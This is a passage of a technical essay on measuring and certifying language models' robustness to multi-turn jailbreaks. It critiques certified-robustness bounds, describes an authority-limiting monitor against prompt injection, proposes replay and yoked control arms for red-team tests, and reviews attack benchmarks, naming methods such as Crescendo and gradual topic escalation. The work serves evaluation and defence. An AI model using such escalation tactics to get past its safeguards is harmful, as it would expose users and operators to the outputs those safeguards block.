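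A state s, which is a point in a space of numerical summaries, represents the conversation so far. This space is divided into a safe and an unsafe region. At each turn the attacker sees the state and sends a message within a fixed edit distance of a *reference message*, so it can insert, delete or replace only a few characters. The model's reply then leads to a new state. The *k-turn certified robustness*, ρ_k, is the probability that the conversation stays in the safe region for all k turns against the worst such attacker. The adaptive value V_A for this class of attackers is therefore 1 − ρ_k.

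Let p be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe states and all permitted messages. Then

ρ_k ≥ p^k.

This is the earlier every-history bound, written as a probability of survival. With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. It stays at or above 0.9 for only two turns.

Liu and colleagues propose two ways to improve the simple method. One, *mode decomposition*, groups similar states into *modes* and finds separate bounds for staying safely within a mode and for moving safely between modes. In one example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within modes and three moves between them. Each turn within a mode is safe with probability 0.98 and each move with probability 0.7, so the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 ≈ 0.24. They compare this with 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 for the simple method.

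A p of 0.9 is inconsistent with moves that are safe only 70% of the time, because the simple bound takes p as the lowest probability over all permitted turns, including moves between modes. If the 70% figure is right, p is at most 0.7, and the simple bound is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If p is 0.9, every move is at least 90% safe, and the bound with modes rises to 0.52.

Separating the modes can therefore help by more than the example suggests, but only if the attacker can't keep returning to the most dangerous kind of turn. The limit of three moves has to hold for every conversation the attacker could bring about. If the attacker can change mode at every turn, the bound with modes also falls to 0.7^20. If the attacker can start in the weakest mode and stay there, the decomposition gives no improvement on p^k.

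*Persistence* is a condition on the *safety margin*, the distance from the current state to the unsafe region. A system has (α, β)-persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. Liu and colleagues show that ρ_k is then at least β^k and present this as an improvement on p^k when β is greater than p.

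By Liu and colleagues' definitions, β can't be greater than p, because staying safe and keeping most of the margin is never more likely than staying safe. The condition has to hold for every state and attacker, including those for which the chance of staying safe is lowest. Persistence can therefore seem to improve the bound only if the estimate of p is too low. For example, they calculate that β = 0.98 guarantees 90% safety for five turns, while p = 0.9 guarantees it for only one. But β = 0.98 implies that p is at least 0.98, so the simple bound also gives five turns.

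### Estimating a worst case by sampling

Liu and colleagues apply MTCR to six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to five character edits per message. To estimate the safety of a mode, they make 100 random edits to prompts and count how often the model responds safely. They estimate β in a similar way and use a confidence interval to allow for sampling error.

Averaging over random edits measures safety against an attacker who makes random typing errors. The certificate requires p, the safety rate under the worst permitted edit, which an average can't provide. There are more than 10^13 ways to replace five letters in a 50-letter message. If one edit in 10,000 always causes a failure, a random sample of 100 misses every such edit 99% of the time. The true p is then 0, but the estimate may be close to 1. A confidence interval doesn't solve this, because it covers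 only the error in the average.

Kumar and colleagues also rely on sampling, but their theorem converts an average measured without an attacker into a bound for the worst attacker. This works because the agent adds noise to its own observations when it plays. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the share of safe responses directly as the estimate of the worst case.

Some of the published numbers also contradict the theory. For LLaMA-2, the paper gives p as 0.78 and β as 0.79, although β can't be larger than p. Its formula for combining modes with persistence equals the bound from modes alone multiplied by β^τ, where τ is the number of moves between modes, so the combined bound can't be higher if both use the same estimates. Yet the reported combined bound for LLaMA-2 is higher at every conversation length, for example 0.36 compared with 0.34 for five turns.

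The printed algorithm also gives a starting value of 0 to modes that don't contain the opening state, which is an error because the algorithm finds the worst route through the modes by taking minima. With the four separate modes used in the main experiments, the combined bound would always be 0, and the algorithm would fall back on β^k. For LLaMA-2 over five turns, β^k is 0.31, so the reported 0.36 must have come from a different calculation.

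The attacks used to check the bounds were weak. One made random edits to each message. The other also made random edits, but followed ten handwritten templates that led from a harmless topic to a forbidden request, such as from home improvement to locks to picking a lock. This second attacker is committed, because its templates are fixed and its edits are random, although Liu and colleagues call it adaptive because it imitates Crescendo, a method that reacts to the model's replies.

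GPT-4o stayed safe through five turns in 88% of the conversations with random edits and 78% of those with templates, compared with a certified 55%. LLaMA-2 stayed safe in 66% and 55%, compared with a certified 36%. These results don't confirm the certificates, since a weak attack would probably leave the safety rate above the bound even if the bound were wrong. The templates also produce new messages instead of small edits to a reference message, so the certificate doesn't apply to them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

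The paper also gives conditions for proving persistence instead of estimating it. These conditions limit how far a message, a reply and the ordinary course of the conversation can move the state in one turn. If the total possible movement is at least as large as the safety margin, the proof gives β = 0, which happens in many practical settings, according to the paper.

The remaining bound, p^k, is valid if someone can prove a value for p. Liu and colleagues list several existing methods that certify a model's response to a single input. A designer could use one of these for each turn only if its bound holds after every possible earlier conversation. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the changes that the method permits. An adaptive attacker who can alter only five characters of each message is much weaker than an ordinary user, who can type anything.

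### An authority limit outside the model

*Composable Trust for Language Models* puts the guarantee in ordinary code, so no one has to predict how a model will respond. The system reads text from four sources, which it ranks by trust: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A language model writes the answer, but a separate program, the *monitor*, decides which task the system performs and whether it may take any outside action.

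The monitor sets a text's trust level by its source, regardless of its content. Anything derived from several sources gets the level of the least trusted one. Text can't raise its own level, so a web page gains no authority from the instructions it contains. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it have a high enough level.

The proof checks 8,729 combinations of inputs and finds none in which an untrusted source changes the task or authorizes an action. A further argument extends the result to combinations of any size. The probability of this failure is therefore zero. This holds whether an attacker wrote a message in advance or after seeing the system's earlier replies, because the monitor never uses the message's wording.

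The guarantee depends on the operator, the program that labels each source, the monitor and the component that carries out actions, but not on the language model's behavior. Even a model trained by its supplier to follow hidden instructions couldn't authorize an action. The proof doesn't cover the text of the answer, however, so false information from a web page might still appear in a summary.

To protect the text, the system asks the model to remove commands from less trusted sources, then labels what is left with its trust level. The paper only measures how well this works on a fixed set of attacks that tried to give the model new instructions. The defence raised the share of attacks that failed from 27% to 94% (95% confidence interval 88% to 97%). In one successful attack, the system wrote a haiku instead of summarizing the relationship between two characters.

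The paper then tested attackers who had up to ten attempts to revise their text in each of 30 scenarios. The defence held in 87% of the scenarios, both against an attacker who had a reconstruction of the defence and against one who worked from the system's outputs. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval runs from 70% to 95%. The defence may therefore work as well, or nearly as well, against these attackers as against the fixed attacks, or it may fail 30% of the time.

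Like the attackers that Jain and colleagues tested, these attackers adapted between attempts but were committed within each one. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how well the defence would perform against someone who changes strategy during a conversation. The authority limit covers that case without further testing.

### Averages, samples and invariants

Other guarantees for conversations cover different attackers. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) also treat dialogue as a Markov decision process. Their system generates several guesses at the user's intent, scores them and favours those with better expected results over the rest of the conversation. They prove that this selection improves the expected score over the original model's.

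The modeled user can react to the assistant, but the guarantee concerns an average for a given kind of user and doesn't limit the probability of failure against the worst user. An assistant that failed in 80% of attacks could satisfy such a guarantee by reducing that rate to 79%.

A tester can get an absolute limit by sampling conversations. Suppose the tester draws 3,000 scripts at random from a fixed collection, runs each in a new session and sees no failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for scripts drawn this way is at most 0.1%. This certificate covers an attacker who picks scripts at random from the same collection. It doesn't limit V_C, because an attacker could choose the most effective script, which a random sample can easily miss.

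The tester could instead run 3,000 conversations with an automated attacker that reacts to each reply. The same calculation would then apply to an adaptive attacker, but only to that program run with the same settings. A different attacker could have a much higher success rate.

A *dialogue invariant* is a property that holds at the start of a conversation and that no single turn can break, whatever the user sends and the model replies. It therefore holds after every turn, against any adaptive attacker. The authority limit in *Composable Trust for Language Models* works this way.

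An assistant that issues refunds could have a simpler invariant. The payment program keeps a running total of the refunds in each session and rejects any refund that would take the total above £500. A customer may persuade the assistant to approve refunds it should have refused, but can't get more than £500 in one session. The limit has to apply to everything the attacker controls, since a customer who can open ten sessions could get £5,000.

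This method works only for properties that a program can check reliably. A filter can ensure that the exact text "7391" never appears in a reply, but the assistant might still write "seven, three, nine, one".

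## Designing a multi-turn test that separates the two attackers

For failures that no program can check reliably, developers have to rely on tests. A tester can send an assistant conversations written in advance, or let an attacker, usually another language model, write each message after reading the last reply. The first method's score is only a lower bound on V_C and the second's is only a lower bound on V_A, so the difference between the scores may not equal the adaptivity gap.

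### Two lower bounds

The success rate of the best script in a test suite can't exceed V_C, the maximum over all scripts, and the suite's average is lower than its best script's rate unless all the scripts are equally good. An interactive attacker uses one of the strategies that V_A covers, so its success rate can't exceed V_A. These bounds apply to true rates. A measured rate may be too high by chance, or because the judge counts harmless replies as failures.

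The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the gap between V_C and V_A in either direction. Suppose V_C and V_A are both 60%, but the best script in the suite succeeds 20% of the time and the interactive attacker 50%. The scores differ by 30 points even though the gap is zero. If instead V_C is 30% and V_A is 90%, the best script might score 30% and the interactive attacker 35%, a difference of 5 points when the gap is 60.

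Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by the threat model, which covers the attacker's requests, what counts as success and the conditions of the attack. They liken comparing rates that estimate different quantities to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a harm rate depends on how the tester elicits harm, scores replies and draws samples, as well as on the model. Moving from scripts to an interactive attacker often changes several of these things at once.

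A test that finds no harm can also be weak evidence of safety. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, using a suite of 520 prompts. A clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which barely separates the two. An attacker that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% against safe ones is far more informative, because one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. If it succeeded equally often against both, its failure would provide no evidence. A tester can check the attacker beforehand on a simulated system with known values. In the random-digit system, for example, an attacker that wins only 10% of its sessions isn't using what it reads.

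Testing can show whether a particular attacker does better because it reacts to the replies. Five groups of sessions, or *arms*, help separate that explanation from others. Testing alone can't establish the gap, because that would require an upper bound on V_C.

### The five arms

1. *Fixed scripts.* The tester prepares scripts in practice sessions, then sends them to new sessions.
2. *Interactive attacker.* The attacker reads each reply before writing its next message.
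3. *Replay.* The tester sends the messages from every interactive session, successful or not, to a fresh session.
4. *Repeated sampling.* The tester sends one fixed script to many fresh sessions.
5. *Unrelated replies.* The same attacker program writes messages to a live session, but the replies it reads come from a different session.

All the arms need the same number of messages per session, sessions per request and attempts in total. A conversation that an attacker abandons or restarts counts as an attempt. The arms also need equal practice, so if the adaptive attacker's developers tuned it on 500 sessions, the script writers should also have 500.

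Matching budgets can be difficult. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares real feedback, placebo feedback and no feedback for a language model that writes software tests. The two feedback arms had equal numbers of model calls and outputs, but the no-feedback arm matched them only in outputs. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for testers to specify the attempt budget in advance and lock the model version. Running the arms in random order over the same days also helps, since a hosted model may change during the test.

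One judge should score every transcript without knowing which arm it came from. All sessions should run to the same number of turns, because if the interactive attacker stops as soon as it succeeds, a replay of its shorter script has fewer chances to cause a failure.

### What replay and repetition isolate

Some published tests already include both scripted and interactive attacks. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tests mental health conversations with a simulated user that either follows a preset path of increasing pressure or chooses each move based on the assistant's last reply. Using the same simulator for both attackers removes some differences between them, but the adaptive one may still do better simply because it writes better messages. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much seeing the replies helped.

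Replay deals with this problem by reusing the interactive attacker's own messages. Each message responds to the current session in the interactive arm, but to an earlier session in the replay arm, where the target's new replies may be different. The difference in scores therefore measures how much this attacker gains from fitting its messages to the current session. Because the tester fixes the messages before the new session starts, replay is also a committed attack, and its success rate is another lower bound on V_C.

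During a replay, the system has to write new replies to the attacker's old messages. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) points out that several multi-turn benchmarks use static contexts instead. If a tester reuses the old replies too and asks the system only for the final reply, the test measures the chance of failure after that particular history. The attacker still benefits from having reacted to the old replies, so the score may be as high as the interactive one.

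Repeated sampling shows how much of a success rate comes from trying again. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language models given up to ten attempts at a problem. In mathematics, retrying without feedback raised accuracy by 20.7 points, compared with 36.9 points when the best teacher model commented on each attempt. Across four kinds of problem, the gain from retrying alone was 43% to 56% of the gain with the best teacher. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models repairing programs, no type of feedback beat blind resampling with the same number of outputs.

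These experiments concern problem-solving, but the same confusion can arise with attacks. Varying results for one script don't prove that an interactive attacker has an advantage, since the early replies may reveal nothing useful.

### Replies from an unrelated session

In the unrelated-replies arm, the attacker still works turn by turn and adjusts to what it reads, but the replies come from another session, the *donor*. Its messages therefore don't depend on the live system's responses, which makes it a committed adversary by definition. As long as the two sessions share no secret or other random draw, its success rate can't exceed V_C. This control is a proposal based on the definitions, and the most similar published controls were used to study learning and feedback rather than attacks.

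Psychologists call such a control *yoked*. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) describes the classic experiment, in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel while its partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Schulz applies the design to two copies of a language model in training. One copy's rewards depend on its answers, and the other copy receives the same rewards whatever it answers. Church had criticized yoked experiments because differences between the two animals can bias the comparison. That objection doesn't apply to identical copies of a model or to two runs of the same attacker program.

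Yoking matches the feedback but not the behaviour that results from it. In Schulz's first experiment, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes and the yoked copies in only 634, so the two groups had practised different answers. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both trained on the same answers. An attack test needs a replay arm for a similar reason. Unrelated replies may lead the attacker to write worse messages, whereas a replay keeps the original ones.

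All the replies should come from one donor session and appear at their original turns. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) constructs yoked feedback this way for agents that exchange signals. The stream stays coherent and keeps the frequency of each signal, but is unrelated to the agent's current situation. If the interactive attacker also receives verdicts on its progress, the control should receive the donor's verdicts, since real ones would reveal something about the live session.

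The donor session can be about the same request or a different one. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which tests why small models repeat a software call that has just failed, uses a different failed call as a placebo. That call shares most of its text with the correct call, so some of the effect remains, and the paper suggests using an unrelated call instead. Similarly, in an attack test, a donor session about a different request reveals less, but its replies may make so little sense that they confuse the attacker. A tester can run both versions to see whether the choice matters.

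If the attacker program is deterministic and the donor is its own earlier session on the same request, the program writes the same messages again. This arm is then identical to a replay, so the tester can leave it out.

The tester should also check that the attacker reacts to replies. A language model's next message may vary even when the reply is identical, so swapping the reply has to change the message by more than this variation. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) makes such a comparison for a language model that adapts other models using a record of past scores. Changing only the notation of the scores had no detectable effect beyond resampling. Reassigning the scores changed the next action by more than resampling did, with an interval of 0.073 to 0.108 on the paper's distance scale.

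### A model with two modes

Suppose a model is permissive in half its sessions and strict in the other half, and its first reply shows which. The attacker then has time for one of two tactics.

| | Permissive session | Strict session | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic A | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Tactic B | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| The better tactic for each session | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A committed attacker has to choose a tactic before the first reply, so it does best with tactic A, which gives V_C = 45%. An adaptive attacker uses A in permissive sessions and B in strict ones, which gives V_A = 70%, 25 percentage points higher.

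When the tester replays the interactive attacker's messages, half the scripts use A and half use B, regardless of the new session's mode, so the success rate is (45% + 35%)/2 = 40%. An attacker that reads unrelated replies also uses each tactic half the time and succeeds in 40% of sessions. Both rates are 5 points below V_C because relying on the wrong session's reply is worse than always using A. Subtracting either rate from the interactive score therefore gives 30 points, which overstates the gap by 5. The replay and unrelated-reply arms show that the attacker uses the live replies, but the best fixed script gives a better estimate of V_C.

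The scores also depend on how many sessions the attacker gets for each request. With two sessions, an attack counts as successful if the model fails in either one. We assume the model draws its mode anew for each session.

| Arm | One session per request | Two sessions per request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts (A, then B) | 45% | 64% |
| Interactive attacker | 70% | 91% |
| Replay | 40% | 64% |
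| Repeated sampling of A | 45% | 70% |
| Unrelated replies | 40% | 64% |

To detect the difference between p_1 = 45% and p_2 = 70% with one session per request, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)))² / (p_2 − p_1)²

sessions per arm, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The formula gives about 60 sessions per arm. A more cautious calculation with a continuity correction gives 68. If the tester makes four comparisons and divides the 5% equally among them, the formula gives 86, so it saves effort to choose one main comparison in advance.

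Sixty sessions per arm can show a difference but not measure it precisely. If 27 of 60 scripted sessions and 42 of 60 interactive ones succeed, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 to 42 points. Detecting the 5-point difference between tactic A and the replay would take about 1,500 sessions per arm. The calculation assumes the sessions are independent, so 60 sessions on six requests may provide much less information than 60 on different requests.

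Before the main test, the tester has to find out that A is the better script. With 60 practice sessions for each tactic, the tester would choose B about one time in eight. In those cases, the committed score would be around 35%, and the gap would seem to be 35 points instead of 25.

### Scripts kept because they worked once

A script saved from a successful interactive session may fail when replayed. In the two-mode example, only about 41% of these scripts would succeed in a fresh session. A tester who counted the original successes would report a replay score of 100% and miss the attacker's dependence on the replies.

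Choosing the best of many scripts causes a similar error. Suppose 50 scripts each succeed 45% of the time, and the tester runs each one ten times. There is a 75% chance that at least one script will succeed eight times or more. If the tester reports that script's score as V_C, committed attacks will seem stronger than the best adaptive attack, which succeeds 70% of the time. The score will then fall sharply when the tester runs the script again. The tester can avoid this error by selecting scripts in one set of sessions and scoring them in another.

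In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared automated attack prompts accepted after one harmful verdict with prompts that had to get ten in a row. The stricter selection raised the success rate by 12 to 30 points on a later test that also required ten harmful verdicts. Some prompts had passed selection only because of a lucky verdict, so a rerun needs a new verdict as well as a new reply.

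The tester should estimate V_C from the share of fresh sessions in which the attack script succeeds. Requiring ten successes in a row instead measures the attack's reliability, and a script that works 90% of the time passes that test only 35% of the time.

### Unequal attempts

In the two-mode example, repeating tactic A in two sessions succeeds about 70% of the time, the same rate as the interactive attacker achieves in one session. A tester who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that reacting doesn't help. If the interactive attacker had three sessions and the script only one, the scores would be 97% and 45%, and the gap would seem twice as large as it is.

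Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish success in one attempt from success in the best of many attempts. The tester can avoid mixing the two by reporting each arm's success rate after one session, two sessions and so on. If a difference between the arms disappears when both have had the same number of sessions, it came from one arm's extra attempts.

Testers can calculate these figures from the single-session rate with the formula for independent attempts only if they know that sessions are independent. If the model kept the same mode for every session on a request, running A twice would succeed in 57.5% of cases instead of 70%, because a second attempt rarely helps when the model is strict.

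### A judge that also guides the attacker

In some tests, the judge that scores the attack also influences the attacker's next move. *The Slow Drift of Support*, for instance, uses one language model both to look for signs that the assistant's boundaries are weakening and to plan the next message. An attacker guided this way may succeed by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a system never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of its replies. A script with one attempt scores 10%. An attacker that can try five times and stops at the first flagged reply scores 41%. The error can be larger if the attacker learns what the judge tends to flag. Li and colleagues found that text optimized against a judge can substantially inflate the judge's scores, and that a judge's vulnerability depends heavily on its model and instructions.

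*CART* (2026) shows how to separate a judge's two roles, scoring replies and guiding the attacker. The experiment paired each of seven attacking models with each of seven judges, for 49 runs against the model Kimi. A judge's feedback affected what the attacker tried next, so a high score could reflect either lenient judging or useful guidance. As a control, every judge also scored the same stored prompts and replies, with no attacker involved.

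One judge model can guide the attacker during the test, and a second, independent judge model can score the stored transcripts from all the arms afterwards. If switching to the second judge lowers the interactive arm's score much more than the scripted arm's, the interactive attacker was probably exploiting the first judge's errors. People should also check a sample of the transcripts, since both models may make the same mistakes.

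### Assuming that temperature zero makes replies fixed

A model's replies can vary even at temperature zero, so a tester who runs each script only once may miss some of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open model, was asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

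The variation comes from rounding. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. Other people's traffic can therefore change which token has the highest probability. When Thinking Machines Lab used a method that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the faster version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

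Testers can get the same protection by running an open model themselves. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, is about 34% slower on average. The mode also lets users set a random seed for each request, which makes replies reproducible at temperatures above zero. *GYROval* (2026) points out that hosted services currently don't guarantee reproducible replies. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

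Two responses can be worded differently and still reflect the same decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical variation has a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly any on those near 0 or 1. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero gave the same refusal verdict as five runs combined in 98.7% of cases, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Small differences can still add up over a conversation. If each of 20 turns had an independent 1.3% chance of a different verdict, at least one verdict would differ in 23% of sessions.

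The repeated-sampling arm reveals this error if runs of the same script produce different transcripts.

Testing at temperature zero can also measure the wrong system. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller, in whose example lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changes the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The effect could be larger in the two-mode example. If the model always started in its permissive mode at temperature zero, both attackers would use tactic A and succeed 80% of the time. The test would show no gap, although the gap would still be 25 points at the temperature users normally get.

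## Judging the results of multi-turn tests of language models

Published tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker caused the failure within its budget. If the rate rises when the attacker gets more turns, this may be because the attacker reacts to the replies, because it has more attempts, or because a lenient judge has more replies to wrongly count as failures. Each comparison below uses only some of the five arms, so most can't separate these causes.

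### Success over many attempts

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much repetition alone could contribute. Three attacking models each faced three defending models in 21 scenarios, five times per combination, which makes 945 contests, or 315 per defender. In their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Jain and colleagues report success rates of 0 to 1% on the first attempt and 8.3 to 19.0% over 15 attempts. (The full paper's totals are slightly lower.)

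As calculated earlier, 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. This is well within the reported range of 8% to 19%, so the rise from 1% doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned anything from the replies.

The calculation also doesn't show that they learned nothing, because it assumes that every scenario has the same 1% chance per attempt. If 20 of the 21 scenarios were impossible and the last had a 21% chance per attempt, the average on the first attempt would still be 1%, but 15 attempts would raise it only to 4.6%, because extra attempts at the impossible scenarios would be wasted. With a first-attempt average of 1%, 15 independent attempts can produce at most 14%.

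The first-attempt rates are also imprecise. Three successes in 315 contests are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 0.2% to 2.8%, which would give between 3% and 34% over 15 attempts. Even a defender that never failed on the first attempt could have a true rate of almost 1%. (These intervals treat the contests as independent, although many share a scenario.)

The earlier comparison with attackers that couldn't see their previous attempts is better evidence that learning between sessions helped attackers search for an attack, at least in the three scenarios tested. But each session contains a single input, so no result from this benchmark can show a gap between V_A and V_C.

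A model with a low average failure rate can also be weak in a particular scenario, which matters for a worst-case claim. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall failure rate reported in the abstract, 8.3%, but attackers beat it in 60% of contests on one scenario (95% interval 36% to 80%). GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed in 7% of contests on the same scenario. The three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of the attacks that similar attackers would find.

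### Changing the budget and the judge

*MT-JailBench* compares five published attack programs on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In the original setting, each program has the budget its developers gave it, up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the limited setting, it has at most ten exchanges and can't start again after failing. The benchmark scores each attack both with the program's own judge and under a stricter rule that requires three judges to all agree that the attack succeeded.

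The success rates against GPT-4o were as follows.

| Attack program | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

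Crescendo moves from fourth place to first when every attack has the same budget and judge. The smaller budget halves ActorBreaker's success rate but hardly affects Crescendo's, which rises by 5 points, a difference of eight requests that could be chance. Changing the judge has an even larger effect on FITD, whose success rate falls by 69 points. When both the budget and the judge are controlled, CoA's success rate on GPT-5 falls from 81.1% to 11.3%.

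These comparisons measure the effects of search effort and judging, so they provide little evidence about the difference between V_A and V_C. They do show how large a spurious gap could be. A tester who gave a fixed script 10 exchanges and a strict judge, but gave an interactive attacker 50 exchanges and a lenient judge, could easily find a 50-point difference that had nothing to do with the attacker's ability to react.

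Some attack programs can also return to an earlier point in the conversation, delete what followed and try again. This makes them stronger than the adaptive adversary that defines V_A, who gets one run and can't take a message back. In the two-mode example, the best adaptive attacker succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker could delete a strict first reply once and have the model draw its mode again, the session would be permissive 75% of the time, and the success rate would rise to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%. A result obtained with such deletions is a valid lower bound on V_A only if real attackers can make them too and the specification allows for this.

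### Fixed plans and interactive attackers

Crescendo and X-Teaming took the first two places on all four models in *MT-JailBench* when budget and judge were controlled. Both write each message during the conversation ("online"), while the other three programs plan theirs beforehand ("offline"). This looks like evidence that reacting to the model's replies helps, and *MT-JailBench* suggests that it may be.

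However, all three offline programs revise a planned message when the model refuses it, so they are adaptive too. The five programs also use different instructions and strategies, and a program may do well because it writes better messages. Swapping only the message writers doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the writers differ in both style and timing. A cleaner test would run the same writer twice, once with access to the model's replies and once without.

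Experts can disagree about which attacks are fixed. In *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), two reviewers classified each method. They initially disagreed about five, and one of the main points of disagreement was whether a method updated its strategy during the attack or only while preparing for it. A reader therefore has to check what the attack program does after the model refuses, since a label such as "offline" may describe only how its messages were first drafted.

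*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and interactive attackers more directly. It trains an interactive attacker that decides when to stop and compares it with 12 earlier attacks. With one attempt at each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the best earlier fixed planner, SEMA, succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash 54.8% of the time. The best earlier interactive attacker, X-Teaming, succeeded 43.8% of the time, and the new attacker succeeded 76.0% of the time.

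A tester who had only the earlier programs would have found fixed plans 11 points more successful than interactive attacks. Since V_A can't be below V_C, that result would have shown only that X-Teaming was far from the best possible strategy. With the new attacker, interactive attacks are 21 points more successful than fixed plans. The model is the same in both comparisons, so the change isn't evidence about its true gap.

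The difference also depends on which model the attackers were trained against. The next table compares SEMA with the new interactive attacker. For the first two targets, both attackers were trained against Llama-3.1-8B. For the other four, Feng and colleagues trained both directly against the target.

| Target | Practised on this target? | AdvBench, fixed | AdvBench, interactive | HarmBench, fixed | HarmBench, interactive |
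|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 79.0% | 77.5% | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 54.8% | 76.0% | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Yes | 54.6% | 68.5% | 61.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 70.6% | 76.9% | 40.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 59.2% | 61.5% | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 59.8% | 61.0% | 26.4% | 38.4% |

On AdvBench, practice against the target nearly removes the interactive attacker's advantage over the fixed planner on three of the five models, and the fixed planner is slightly ahead on one of those. On HarmBench, the interactive attacker leads by at least 11.9 points on every model except Llama. The results may differ because both attackers trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests, so the fixed planner had already practised most of the test. An attacker that has practised the same request on the same model needs the replies less. This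 fits the earlier point that a good script may exist but be hard to find. However, the two collections also used different judges, which could explain part of the difference.

The samples are large enough to detect some of these differences but too small to measure them precisely. On HarmBench, the fixed planner succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 42 of 159 requests and the interactive attacker on 61. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 2 to 22 percentage points.

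Part of the interactive attacker's advantage comes from the scoring rule. The figures above count only the reply to the last message. The fixed planner always sends seven messages, so if the model gives a harmful answer to the fourth and refuses the seventh, the attack counts as a failure. The interactive attacker can stop as soon as it gets a harmful answer.

Feng and colleagues also report how often at least one of the first ten replies was harmful. By that measure, the fixed planner's rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HarmBench rises from 43.4% to 67.9%, while the interactive attacker's rises from 66.7% to 74.8%, so the difference shrinks from 23 points to 7. Averaged over five models, the difference shrinks from 15 points to 5. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed planner has the higher rate, at 92.5% compared with 88.1%.

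The second measure is the relevant one for a guarantee that no reply will be harmful, because a later refusal doesn't undo an earlier harmful reply. But it is biased by conversation length, since the judge can misjudge any reply. A seven-message plan produces seven replies, whereas the interactive attacker's conversations on HarmBench averaged only 3.7 messages against this model.

Extra attempts raised the success rate more than interaction did. Against GPT-5.4 on HarmBench, going from one attempt per request to ten raised the interactive attacker's success rate from 53.5% to 91.8% and the fixed planner's from 40.9% to 81.1%. Ten fixed attempts did far better than one interactive attempt, but the interactive attacker still led by about 11 points when both had ten.

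The formula for independent attempts overestimates the success rate here. If every request had a 40.9% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. The actual rate was 81.1%, presumably because some requests are much harder than others.

If we set aside judging errors, the comparison gives useful lower bounds on both V_C and V_A. But the new attacker differs in its training as well as in its access to the replies, so only a replay arm or an arm with unrelated replies could show how much the replies contributed.

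### What a shortened replay can show

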